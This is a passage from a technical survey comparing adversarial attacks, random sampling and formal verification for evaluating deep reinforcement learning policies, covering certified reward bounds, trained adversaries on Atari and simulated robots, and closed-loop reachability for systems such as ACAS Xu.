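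These failures also remove the guarantee that an attack never overestimates the distance. If the attack in the example finds only inputs where both policies push right, and the procedure uses that result alone, it may record a distance of 6 instead of 2. Because estimates can then be too high or too low, the ranking of policies is even less reliable.

The Mountain Car result therefore reflects this version of the attack more than the difficulty of the search. A Mountain Car policy has only two inputs, position and velocity. A tester could divide each range into 1,000 values and run all 16 policies on all million combinations. That would take about 19 billion multiplications, or 19 seconds at a billion per second. It would give close estimates for every pair of policies unless the suitable inputs occupy an extremely small region. It wouldn't prove anything, but the selection procedure needs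 only good estimates.

### Random samples and ensembles

Amir, Maayan and colleagues also replaced the verifier with random sampling. They drew 1,000 inputs from the unfamiliar range, ran every pair of policies on them, and used the largest difference as the threshold. Like an attack, sampling can underestimate the true largest difference but not overestimate it when there are no conditions on the outputs.

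On Cartpole, sampling worked under all three rules. Under the percentile rule it kept policies 6, 7 and 9, the same three that the verifier-based procedure had chosen, and under the other rules it kept a subset of them. Constrained PGD had kept at least one bad policy under every rule. A gradient attack that does worse than 1,000 random guesses on a problem with four inputs is probably badly set up, so constrained PGD's failure on Cartpole is weak evidence against gradient attacks in general.

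Random sampling may have done better because it tested every pair on the same 1,000 inputs. Its estimates were probably too low by similar proportions, which preserves the ranking of the pairs, while an attack can get stuck on one pair and succeed on the next. It is also easy to combine the two searches by starting the attack from the best random input and keeping the best input seen so far. The resulting estimate is never lower than the one from sampling alone.

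Sampling also kept only good policies from the longer-trained Aurora set. It was less reliable on the briefly trained set, where the combined rule kept two good policies but at least one of the other rules kept a bad one.

Mountain Car was again the worst case. For over a third of the pairs, none of the 1,000 samples produced negative outputs, so the procedure had to use partial results. With the max rule, 12 policies survived, including at least two of the four bad ones. Constrained PGD failed on a similar share of pairs, which suggests that many of these pairs have very few, or no, inputs on which both policies push left.

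A further test used *ensembles*, groups of networks whose disagreement on an input is used to measure uncertainty. Amir, Maayan and colleagues ran all 560 possible groups of three Cartpole policies on 10,000 random unfamiliar inputs and looked for the groups whose outputs varied least. Even the group with the lowest variance included policy 8, a bad policy that the verifier-based procedure had removed.

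They take this as further support for verification, but the ensemble test changed the selection method as well as the search, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier. It looked for any three policies that agreed with one another, whereas the original procedure removes policies that disagree with the whole set. The ensemble test also used variance across the samples instead of the largest difference. The original procedure chose well on Cartpole with a tenth as many random inputs, so the change of selection method is the more likely cause of the failure.

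### Disagreement as a stand-in for failure

Strong disagreement between two policies on an input is not a violation, because it doesn't show which policy is wrong and the input may never occur in operation. The study therefore compares attacks and verifiers as ways of finding the largest disagreement, and it tests whether finding a larger one leads to a better choice of policy. It doesn't count crashes or dropped connections that one method found and the other missed.

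Independent work gives some reason to expect disagreement and error to be correlated. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, report that when they trained a network twice with different seeds, the two versions disagreed on unlabelled test data at a rate very close to their error rate. But they measured average disagreement on ordinary test data, whereas the pairwise threshold is the worst case over a range of unfamiliar inputs, and the two can be very different.

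Policies can also agree and all be wrong. *Bound to Disagree* uses disagreement to bound the difference between two models' error rates. It then bounds one model's error by comparing it with a reference model that has its own guarantee. Without such a reference, disagreement limits how far apart the two error rates can be, but not how high both are. The 16 policies in each of these sets have no such reference. They also share a network design, training algorithm and training environment, so they could well share a fault.

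Amir, Maayan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may also discard a policy that solves the task in a different way, because it assumes a single correct solution. They add that it can't guarantee that the surviving policies are correct, even when a verifier computes every threshold.

A tester who can simulate the unfamiliar conditions could skip the procedure and rank the policies by reward, which is how Amir, Maayan and colleagues labelled them. Measuring disagreement is more useful when the tester knows the possible range of inputs but not how often each will occur. The researchers tested this on Aurora by changing how often the simulator drew different network conditions from the same ranges. The policies that the verifier-based procedure had removed as bad still earned low rewards.

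## Attacked rewards and certified bounds over whole episodes

The comparisons so far cover single decisions or, at most, short loops. In operation, a faulty sensor or an attacker may disturb every observation in an episode, and each wrong action changes the situation the policy faces next. The relevant measure is then the reward the policy still earns under the worst possible series of disturbances.

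### A decision process with an adversary

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, probabilities $p$ for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds a set $B(s)$ of observations that an adversary may show the policy when the true state is $s$. This gives a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$. In most experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation within $\varepsilon$ of $s$ on each input, as in a small-disturbance query.

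At each step, the adversary $\nu$ picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The policy $\pi$ acts on that observation, but the world moves on from the true state $s$. In the robot example, the adversary can change a laser reading but can't move the obstacle. The policy's worst-case value is

$$V_{\min}(s) = \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad s_0 = s, \quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)).$$

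*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also lets the adversary randomize its choices, but some deterministic adversary always does at least as much damage.

A toy task from Zhang and colleagues, with three states, two actions and no neural network, shows how much an adversary can reduce a policy's value. At every step the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a perfect policy has a value of $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$. The right action in the first state is wrong in the other two, so an adversary that can make any state look like any other can make the perfect policy choose wrongly every time, reducing its value to 0. A policy that picks either action with equal probability in every state has a value of 50 with or without the adversary, because its choices don't depend on the state it observes.

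### A bracket around the worst case

For most tasks nobody can compute the worst-case reward directly, but attacks and proofs limit it from opposite sides:

$$\text{certified lower bound} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case reward} \;\le\; \text{reward under the best attack found}.$$

The right-hand side holds because the minimum is taken over a set of adversaries that includes every attack. If a policy's total reward is 80 undisturbed and 60 under attack, with a certified lower bound of 25, the worst disturbances reduce its reward by at least 20 and at most 55. These figures don't determine whether the true worst-case reward is closer to 25 or to 60.

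The two numbers must refer to the same policy, starting states and $B(s)$. Attacked rewards are averages over a limited number of episodes, often 50, so they have some sampling error.

### Attacks that choose one disturbance at a time

The Atari attack by Huang and colleagues applies FGSM separately to each observation. Its smallest disturbances show how sensitive the policies are, but they wouldn't work through an ordinary camera, because a change of 0.001 per pixel is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image and rounding removes it. They also changed a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, this drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Disturbances computed on one policy often worked on another for the same game, though less well.

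Pattanaik and colleagues compute one gradient, try several random distances along it, and keep the disturbed observation that leads to the worst action, judged by the policy's own value estimates for the true state. On Cartpole and Mountain Car, both this attack and their random-noise search lowered reward more than Huang and colleagues' attack did. Because Cartpole has only four inputs and Mountain Car only two, checking the candidates may matter more there than having a good gradient.

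For continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues found that this attack's gradient also included how the critic's rating changed with the state, so the search could drift towards observations that merely looked like bad states. Holding the true state fixed in the critic made the attack more successful.

They also proposed two attacks that don't need the policy's original critic. The maximal action difference attack searches for the observation that changes the action most. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack trains a new critic on the finished policy's behaviour. The training penalises large changes in the critic's estimates after tiny changes in the action, because these make its gradients misleading. The attack then follows the new critic's gradient.

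### Why step-by-step attacks overrate a policy

All of these attacks choose each disturbance as if it were the last. A critic estimates the reward that follows an action on the assumption that the policy will see true observations from then on. That assumption is false when the attacker will also disturb the next observation.

Suppose a car would earn 20 points on an undisturbed drive. One disturbance makes it brake hard, which loses 3 points and gives the attacker no further opportunity. Another makes it drift towards the edge of the road, which loses 1 point. If left undisturbed after that, the policy would steer back without further loss, but a second disturbance would send the car off the road and lose 10 more. A step-by-step attack compares only the immediate losses, so it chooses the braking and leaves the car with 17 points. An adversary that plans ahead chooses the drift and leaves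 it with 9. A tester who used only the step-by-step attack would overestimate the policy's score under attack by 8 points.

*Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) shows how to find an adversary that plans ahead. Once the policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is a Markov decision process. The adversary's action is the observation it shows the policy, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. If the process is small and fully known, standard methods solve it exactly. Otherwise the tester can train the adversary by reinforcement learning, which requires running the policy many times but not access to its weights or gradients.

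They compared trained adversaries with a gradient attack like that of Pattanaik and colleagues, which they had found to be the most effective existing one. The table shows the average reward lost by the policies that the adversaries had trained against, at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, where $\varepsilon$ here limits the overall length of the disturbance vector.

| Task | Gradient attack | Trained adversary |
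|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, discrete actions | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| Cartpole | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| LunarLander, a simulated landing craft | none | 17.9% |

The Mountain Car figure of 49.9% is probably somewhat high. Another chart in the paper shows a loss of 28.5%, apparently averaged over several policies, which is still about twice the loss from the gradient attack.

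Gradients can also help a planning adversary learn. In a separate Mountain Car test, the average score was −103 with no attack and −135 under the gradient attack. A trained adversary lowered it to −163, and one that used the policy's gradients to guide its exploration during training lowered it to −174.

### How much the step-by-step attacks missed

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of comparison on simulated walking and running robots, which earn reward mainly for moving forward. They trained the adversaries with PPO. The policies in this table had no special protection, and each reward is an average over 50 episodes.

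| Robot | $\varepsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | RS attack | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 489 | −660 |

The trained adversary led to the lowest reward every time. Under the RS attack, the Ant and HalfCheetah robots almost stopped moving, while the trained adversary made them run backwards.

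The critic attack, based on Pattanaik and colleagues' method, did worse than random noise on two of the four robots, but it doesn't represent gradient attacks in general well. PPO's own critic estimates the value of states, not actions, so in the 2020 study Zhang and colleagues searched for observations that received low values from this critic, whether or not they led to bad actions. If they did the same in 2021, the attack had a weakness that the RS attack avoids.

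Against the RS attack, planning ahead made much less difference. RS alone achieved between 83% and 94% of the drop that the trained adversary caused on these unprotected policies. (For both attacks, the reported reward is the lowest from several settings.)

The difference was larger on policies that Zhang and colleagues had trained to keep their actions nearly constant within $B(s)$. On Walker2d, the best step-by-step attack lowered the reward from 4,487 to 3,668, and the trained adversary lowered it to 2,908. On Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah, the best step-by-step attack achieved only 49% to 58% of the trained adversary's drop, but on Hopper it achieved 98%. Step-by-step attacks therefore overestimated robustness most on three of the four protected policies, and protected policies are the ones a tester is most likely to trust.

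A weak attack can also make a less robust policy look more robust than another. Under the critic attack, the unprotected HalfCheetah policy earned a reward of 5,761 and the protected one earned 3,589. Under the trained adversary, the unprotected policy earned −660 and the protected one earned 3,028.

A trained adversary may not be optimal, because its training can stop at a poor solution, as in any reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this by putting "optimal" in quotation marks. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced another trained adversary, PA-AD, and used it to train more robust policies. Policies trained against the older adversary did slightly better than these when that adversary attacked, but much worse when PA-AD did. The reward under a trained adversary is therefore only an upper limit on the worst-case reward.

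### Certifying one action at a time

Certificates give a lower bound on the worst-case reward. For a policy that chooses from a list of actions, bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit on each action's score over all of $B(s)$. If the chosen action's lower limit is above every other action's upper limit, no permitted disturbance can change the choice at that step.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses such limits while the policy is running. Its method, CARRL, picks the action with the highest certified lower limit. Suppose the network rates action A at 10 and action B at 8. Over all the states that could have produced the current observation, A's value lies between 4 and 12, and B's between 6 and 9. An ordinary policy would pick A, but CARRL picks B because its lower limit is 6, compared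 with 4 for A.

CARRL also limits how much this caution can cost. If $Q_\ell$ and $Q_u$ are the certified limits, $s_0$ is the unknown true state and $a^{*}$ is the best action there, then

$$Q(s_0, a^{*}) - Q(s_0, a_{\text{CARRL}}) \;\le\; \max_a Q_u(a) - Q_\ell(a_{\text{CARRL}}),$$

which is $12 - 6 = 6$ in the example. The limits are easy to compute but loose. An exact minimum over $B(s)$ would be at least as high as the result from a linear programming solver, which in turn would be at least as high as CARRL's one-pass bound. Everett and colleagues accept the looser bound because a robot has to act in real time.

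This certificate applies to the network's estimates of future reward, so it isn't a lower bound on the reward for an episode. Everett and colleagues assume that training has made these estimates correct. The estimates also don't account for disturbances at later steps, and step-by-step attacks have the same limitation.

Their suggestion for ordinary sensor noise has a similar problem over many steps. They propose setting $\varepsilon$ to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of readings. If the errors are independent, the chance that 100 consecutive readings stay within that range is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

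### From certified actions to a certified reward

If the environment is deterministic and every action in an episode is certified, the episode's reward is certified too. The first action can't change, so the second state can't change, and the same argument applies to every later step. The argument fails if even one action is uncertified, because a different action could lead to states that weren't in the original episode.

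Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, handle uncertified steps by following every action that the limits don't rule out. They call the lowest total reward on any resulting path the *absolute worst-case reward*. It is a true lower bound if the policy and the environment are deterministic, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of uncertified steps. Two possible actions at each of 20 uncertified steps give about a million paths, and 100 such steps give about $10^{30}$.

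Their faster alternative, the *greedy worst-case reward*, follows a single path, taking at each step the action with the lowest estimated value among those the limits leave possible. Computing time therefore grows only in proportion to episode length, and Oikarinen and colleagues report that the result is often close to the absolute worst-case reward. But it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true worst case. It can be too high because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the worst episode, or too low because loose limits may include actions that no permitted disturbance would cause.

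Training can make certificates easier to get. RADIAL, a training method by Oikarinen and colleagues, adds a penalty when the bounds for a good action and a worse one overlap. The penalty grows with the difference in value between the actions, since switching between two equally good actions does no harm. Set-based training, a related method for continuous actions, passes whole sets of possible inputs through the network and trains the policy on the results, which keeps the sets of possible outputs small.

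CROP, another certification framework, uses random noise instead of bound propagation. It averages the network's value estimates over many noisy copies of an observation. This average can change only gradually as the observation changes, so if one action's average is clearly the highest, small disturbances won't change which action the policy chooses. CROP also computes lower bounds on total reward, in one version by searching through the possible paths. These certificates apply to the averaged policy, not the original network, and they hold with high probability rather than certainty because they rely on random samples.

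### Why general bounds on the loss are so loose

Some bounds avoid the search through paths. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for every state $s$,

$$V_\pi(s) - V_{\min}(s) \;\le\; 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $V_\pi$ is the policy's undisturbed value, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and $D$ is the most that a permitted disturbance can shift the policy's action probabilities in any state. $D$ runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete change.

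With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $R_{\max} D$ is 19,802. Every value lies between $-100 R_{\max}$ and $100 R_{\max}$, so no disturbance can lower the value by more than $200 R_{\max}$, and the bound is useful only when $D$ is below about 1%. For a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action from a list, $D$ is either 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if a disturbance can change the action in even one state. Russo and Proutiere's bound has the same weakness, with a factor of up to 20,000 under the same conditions. Both bounds treat the worst change in any state as if it could happen at every step.

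Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward cannot be certified for most reinforcement learning tasks, because the environments and rewards are too complicated. In their continuous-control experiments, they could certify limits on how much an action would change, but not on the resulting reward.

### Both numbers for the same policy

Attacks and certified bounds can be compared on Atari games. In the 2020 study, Zhang and colleagues ran 50 episodes per policy, with disturbances of up to one grey level per pixel, and reported the reward under PGD and the share of actions they could certify. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so −21 is a lower bound that needs no proof. The last column combines their results into lower and upper bounds for the tested episodes.

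| Pong policy | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Actions certified | Worst case lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 21 | −21 | 0% | −21 and −21 |
| Trained to resist PGD | 21 | 21 | 0% | −21 and 21 |
| Trained using certified bounds | 21 | 21 | 100% | 21 and 21 |

The attack reduces the ordinary policy's score to −21, the lowest possible, so its worst case is known. The certificates establish the worst case for the policy trained with bounds, and as expected, 50 steps of PGD did not lower its score. The policy trained to resist PGD scores just as well under attack, but the range between its certified lower bound and its attacked score covers every possible score.

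The same training with certified bounds also closed the gap between the attacked reward and the certified lower bound on Freeway. The policy scored 30 with and without the attack, and every action had a certificate. However, an ordinary policy scored higher when undisturbed, at 34.

Certification was less complete on the other two games. On BankHeist, 98.4% of actions had certificates. If the uncertified actions were spread at random, about 20% of 100-step stretches would be fully certified. On RoadRunner, only 47.5% of actions had certificates, and by the same calculation fewer than one in 1,000 ten-step stretches would be fully certified. The certified actions alone therefore give no useful lower bound on the RoadRunner policy's reward. Yet the policy earned 44,678 under 50-step PGD and 44,638 with no attack, a difference well within the sampling error.

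### Weak attack or loose bound?

The published figures don't show whether weak attacks or loose bounds cause the wide gaps on RoadRunner and on the PGD-resistant Pong policy. Raising PGD from 10 steps to 50 made no difference on RoadRunner, but this tests only how thoroughly the attack searches each observation. An adversary that plans ahead might still do more damage, since planning often doubled the damage on the protected walking robots.

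The certified bounds may also be too loose. Bound propagation often gives very wide bounds on networks that weren't trained with it, so it can fail to certify frames where the action is stable. A 0% certification rate therefore doesn't mean that an adversary could change every action.

Part of the gap may also come from the choice of certificate, because certifying every action is a stricter test than certifying the reward. Some actions may really change without lowering the score. In Pong, for example, a brief wrong move may not matter if the ball is moving away.

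A tester could separate these explanations by running a trained adversary on the same policy and giving a sample of the uncertified frames to a complete verifier. If the adversary lowers the score, PGD was too weak. If the verifier proves that most of the actions can't change, the bounds were too loose. If the actions can change but the adversary can't lower the score, the changes may be harmless, although a stronger adversary could still lower it. Zhang and colleagues ran neither test on their Atari policies. They did train adversaries for the walking robots, and the results show that many earlier attacks were weak. But without a certified reward, nobody can tell how far the trained adversaries fell short of the worst case.

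The size of the gap can also depend on how the disturbance is defined. Huang and colleagues' attack changes all four frames that an Atari policy sees at each step, so the policy may see the same frame disturbed differently at successive steps. Russo and Proutiere limited their Pong adversary to the newest frame, where it could move one object by one pixel. Even so, after about 500 episodes of training, the adversary had driven the policy close to the lowest possible score.

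### Exact answers from model checking

In a small environment with known probabilities, a tester can compute the worst case exactly. Zhang and colleagues prove that repeating the following update for every state converges to the worst-case value:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Unlike a step-by-step attack, this calculation uses the value of the next state under continued attack, so it accounts for later steps. Russo and Proutiere solved a 6 × 6 grid world exactly, with an adversary that could shift the policy's apparent position by one square. From most starting squares, the optimal adversary kept the policy from ever reaching its goal. Under an attack like Huang and colleagues', the policy could still reach the goal from many of those squares. An attack like Pattanaik and colleagues'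 came much closer to the optimum but didn't quite match it.

A tester sometimes cares about a *temporal property* rather than total reward. This is a rule about what happens over time, such as "reach the target before hitting an obstacle". Gross and colleagues use model checking to compute an attack's exact effect on such a property. A model checker is a program that works through all the states of a system and calculates the probability that the property holds. Once the policy and the attack are fixed, the environment becomes a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities.

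Suppose that at each step a robot arrives with probability 0.10, crashes with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its chance of crashing before it arrives is $0.01/0.11$, or 9.1%. If an attack raises the crash probability to 0.03 per step and leaves the arrival probability alone, the chance becomes $0.03/0.13$, or 23.1%. The attack therefore raises the chance of a crash by about 14 percentage points, and calculating this directly avoids sampling error and the need to simulate rare crashes.

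That figure is exact for one attack, but another attack might do more harm. To cover all attacks, the tester leaves the choice of disturbance open and has the model checker find the most damaging one in each state, which makes the lower and upper bounds on the property meet. The number of states limits this method. Rounding each of the navigation robot's nine inputs to 100 values would produce $10^{18}$ states, far too many to list, and the result would hold for the rounded model of the arena rather than the arena itself.

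## Whether the violations found lead to failures in operation

Gradient attacks and one-step verification queries usually don't show whether the running system ever receives the inputs they return, or whether the wrong action then causes harm. A few studies check this, either by running a policy from situations that a verifier found or by verifying the policy and its environment together.

### Inputs that the running system never meets

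Suppose a robot starts 100 cm from a wall and drives straight at it in steps of 5 cm. Its policy chooses FORWARD at 30 cm or more and turns away at 25 and 20 cm, but a fault makes it choose FORWARD again at 15 cm. A verification query about readings of 15 cm is SAT, and a gradient attack could find the same violation. In operation, the robot turns away at 25 cm and never reaches 15 cm. The fault matters if somebody puts a box down right in front of the robot.

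Other inputs can't occur at all, because the query treats linked numbers as independent. Pensieve, a video streaming policy, picks the picture quality of the next few seconds of video. It receives the measured network speed and the download time for each of the last eight segments. A segment typically lasts four seconds and the highest quality uses 4.3 megabits per second, so a segment is at most about 17 megabits. A verifier that varies speed and time independently could still return an input with a speed of 6 megabits per second and a download time of 10 seconds, which implies a segment of 60 megabits.

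Including impossible inputs doesn't weaken a proof, since an UNSAT answer then covers more inputs than it needs to, but it does make a SAT answer harder to interpret. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) suggest narrowing the input ranges and running the query again if the tester judges a violation to be unlikely or acceptable. The tester can also add linear conditions that link the inputs, for example to exclude histories with a certain trend.

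Segment size is the product of download speed and download time, so linear conditions can only approximate the relationship. A gradient attack can avoid this problem more easily by choosing the segment size and download time and calculating the speed from them, which keeps the three values consistent in every input it tries.

Narrowing the ranges stops both methods from searching the inputs left out. Someone has to judge that those inputs are rare or harmless, and that judgement may be wrong.

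### Trials on a physical Turtlebot

Amir and colleagues also tested policies on a physical Turtlebot, in experiments they describe as extensive. They report that policies their verifier had rejected were also flawed on the robot. The published evidence is a video. They don't say how many policies or runs they tried, or how many runs ended in a crash or a loop. The description of *Artifact for Paper* covers only software and gives no count either.

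The trials are reasonable evidence that some of the faults found by querying the network also occur on a real robot with imperfect sensors and motors. But the verifier had rejected 778 of the 780 policies, so nearly any policy chosen for a demonstration would have been a rejected one. Comparing the crash rate of rejected policies with that of the two that passed would be more informative.

Counts would be particularly useful for the loops. The proof that a robot repeats a loop forever assumes that every turn is exactly 30° and that the sensors give the same readings each time round. Small errors could eventually push a real robot out of the loop, or they could make no difference.

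Amir and colleagues report no physical trials from violations that the gradient attack found. They argue that a robot that breaks the forward-collision property crashes within two steps, which applies however the tester found the input. The physical trials therefore give no reason to think that the verifier's violations are more dangerous than the attack's, although the verifier found more of them.

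### Starting runs near a violation

Corsi and colleagues did publish collision rates, though from simulation. In their simpler task, Jumping World, the policy moves an agent one cell at a time towards a target on a grid with randomly placed obstacles. Its eight inputs are the agent's noisy position, readings from four sensors that detect obstacles in the neighbouring cells, and the target's coordinates. The property is that the agent never moves towards a neighbouring obstacle. Since each move takes the agent to the intended cell, every violation causes a collision, and a policy with no violations can't collide.

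The researchers trained 25 policies, five from each of five random seeds, and ran each for 500 episodes, or about 120,000 moves. None collided. They then used ProVe to find violations and started new runs from states near them. They call the collision rate in the new runs the *adversarial collision rate*.

| Seed | Reached the target | Collisions, ordinary runs | Unsafe share of the inputs | Collisions, runs started near violations |
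|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0% | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 0% | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 91% | 0% | 0.09% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 93% | 0% | 0.07% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 94% | 0% | 0.06% | 1.1% |

Corsi and colleagues correctly conclude that verification finds dangerous inputs that even long random testing misses. But the violations are probably concentrated in states that the policies seldom visit. If ordinary runs had spread evenly over the input range, 120,000 moves would have included between 60 and 108 violations per policy. Even if only one move in ten began next to an obstacle, we would expect at least six, but there were none.

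The runs that missed the target got stuck in endless loops, which Corsi and colleagues don't count as safety violations. These loops occurred in 5% to 9% of runs, making them the most common operational failure. The collision queries didn't cover them, but ordinary testing exposed them immediately.

The second task is closer to the Turtlebot study. A simulated TurtleBot 4 receives 15 distance readings plus the direction and distance of its target, and the policy sets its speed and rate of turn. These policies sometimes collide in ordinary runs, and far more often when they start near their own violations. The last column comes from a control experiment in which the other four policies started near the violations of the policy from seed 0.

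| Seed | Collisions, ordinary runs | Unsafe share of the inputs | Collisions near the policy's own violations | Collisions near seed 0's violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.4% | 23% | – |
| 1 | 1% | 1.9% | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.8% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.1% | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.8% | 19% | 1% |

The control largely rules out the possibility that the violations lie in places where any policy would struggle, such as tight corners. From states where the first policy crashed in 23% of runs, the others crashed in only 1% to 3%, about as often as in ordinary runs. The violations therefore reflect faults in particular policies, and they lead to collisions in the simulator. Corsi and colleagues found the same pattern in four policies trained with TD3, an algorithm that relies on critics. The policies' collision rates rose from 1–2% in ordinary runs to 12–34% near violations.

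Roughly four in five of the runs that started near a violation ended without a collision. The starting states were only close to the violations, and many probably weren't violations themselves, so this result doesn't show that four in five violations are harmless.

The unsafe share is a poor guide to how often a policy crashes in ordinary use. Corsi and colleagues compared networks of different sizes and kept only policies with similar success and collision rates. In the navigation task, the average unsafe share rose from 1.7% for two hidden layers of 32 units to 4.6% for six layers of 256, even though the policies performed about equally well in ordinary runs. With only four policies of each size and wide variation between them, the trend with size is uncertain.

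In these experiments, Corsi and colleagues compared verification with random sampling and did not run a gradient attack. Their results support searching deliberately for violations, but they don't show that the search has to be formal. A gradient attack might well have found many of the same violations, particularly because the network has only eight inputs.

### Wide-range properties in computer networks

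The Jumping World and navigation properties forbid certain actions near an obstacle, but Zangooei and colleagues study policies for which the wrong actions are hard to list. Their tool, diffRL, runs two copies of a policy on related inputs and compares the results. One property for Pensieve is that a small rise in measured network speed must not lower the picture quality by three levels or more. The first input can lie anywhere in a wide range, so the query covers far more than small changes around one chosen observation.

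They studied three policies: Pensieve; CMARS, which shares out radio capacity among groups of mobile users; and a version of Aurora, the congestion control policy. diffRL splits each CMARS and Pensieve property into a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. The researchers gave each query to up to three verifiers, Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 600 seconds. (Marabou couldn't handle Pensieve's network design.)

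Gurobi was used to check four policies for CMARS against three properties: a policy should not give a group more capacity when other groups need more, should not give it less when its signal gets worse, and should not react strongly to small changes.

| CMARS policy | Queries | Safe | Unsafe | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers, 15 actions | 112 | 84 | 28 | 0 |
| 2 hidden layers, 30 actions | 420 | 416 | 4 | 0 |
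| 3 hidden layers, 15 actions | 112 | 0 | 50 | 62 |
| 3 hidden layers, 30 actions | 420 | 377 | 6 | 37 |
| Total | 1,064 | 877 (82%) | 88 (8%) | 99 (9%) |

The 82% makes the policies look safer than they are. A property holds only if all its queries are safe, and each of the four policies violated each of the three properties at least once.

Many queries with unknown results also turned out to be unsafe. On the policy with three hidden layers and 15 actions, Marabou found violations on 80 queries, compared with 50 for Gurobi and 31 for α,β-CROWN. So at least 30 of the 62 queries on which Gurobi timed out had violations. Gurobi did better than Marabou on the smaller networks, so Zangooei and colleagues recommend using several verifiers.

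Network size also had a large effect on the verification of Pensieve. A version with about 27,000 parameters earned almost the same training reward as one with 103,000, but verification left about 45% fewer queries unresolved. The smaller Pensieve network is clearly the better choice for a team that plans to verify its policy.

On Aurora, all three verifiers proved all three properties when each input could vary over the middle 70% of its range. Over the full ranges, only Gurobi finished in time, and it found violations of every property. This version of Aurora has nine inputs, so the proofs covered only about 4% ($0.7^9$) of the full input space. The violations all have at least one input near one end of its range. Such extremes could be rare, but a congestion controller is most needed when the network is behaving unusually.

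Zangooei and colleagues describe some of the CMARS violations as "operationally meaningful". In the most extreme case, changing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 of 30 units of capacity to 29. In another, a small change cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. They argue that these cases expose weaknesses that ordinary performance measures would be unlikely to reveal.

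The first example may do little damage, because there is hardly any traffic and few other users need the capacity. The second looks more serious, because the queues are about half full, many devices are active, and the group has recently received worse service than it was promised. A cut to 1 unit could worsen its service further, unless the policy restores the capacity at the next decision. Zangooei and colleagues did not run either case in a simulator, so they don't show how long the effect would last or how many users would notice.

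### Closed-loop reachability

Running a policy from a violation shows what happens afterwards, but not whether the system would have reached that state on its own. *Reachability analysis* checks this by finding which states the policy and its environment can reach together. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the reachable states at a given time as all the states the system could be in at that time after starting from a permitted state. The system is safe if no unsafe state is ever reachable. In the wall example, the reachable distances are 100 cm, 95 cm and so on down to 25 cm, so the system never reaches the fault at 15 cm.

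Most tools use larger sets that are certain to contain the reachable states. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) takes this approach to check whether two aircraft can come dangerously close. Because the sets also include states the system cannot reach, a danger found in them may be a false alarm.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, avoid most false alarms by working backwards from collisions. They analyse the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Engineers calculated a huge table of advice by dynamic programming, then trained the networks to reproduce it in much less memory, without using reinforcement learning. The loop of observation, action and new observation is the same as for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the method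 can be applied to such a policy if the system is small enough.

The analysis starts from every possible near mid-air collision, where the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each one, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It keeps only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision, then goes back another second. The collision can happen from a normal start if a chain reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km), where the system is not yet active, but not if every chain runs out of earlier states before that.

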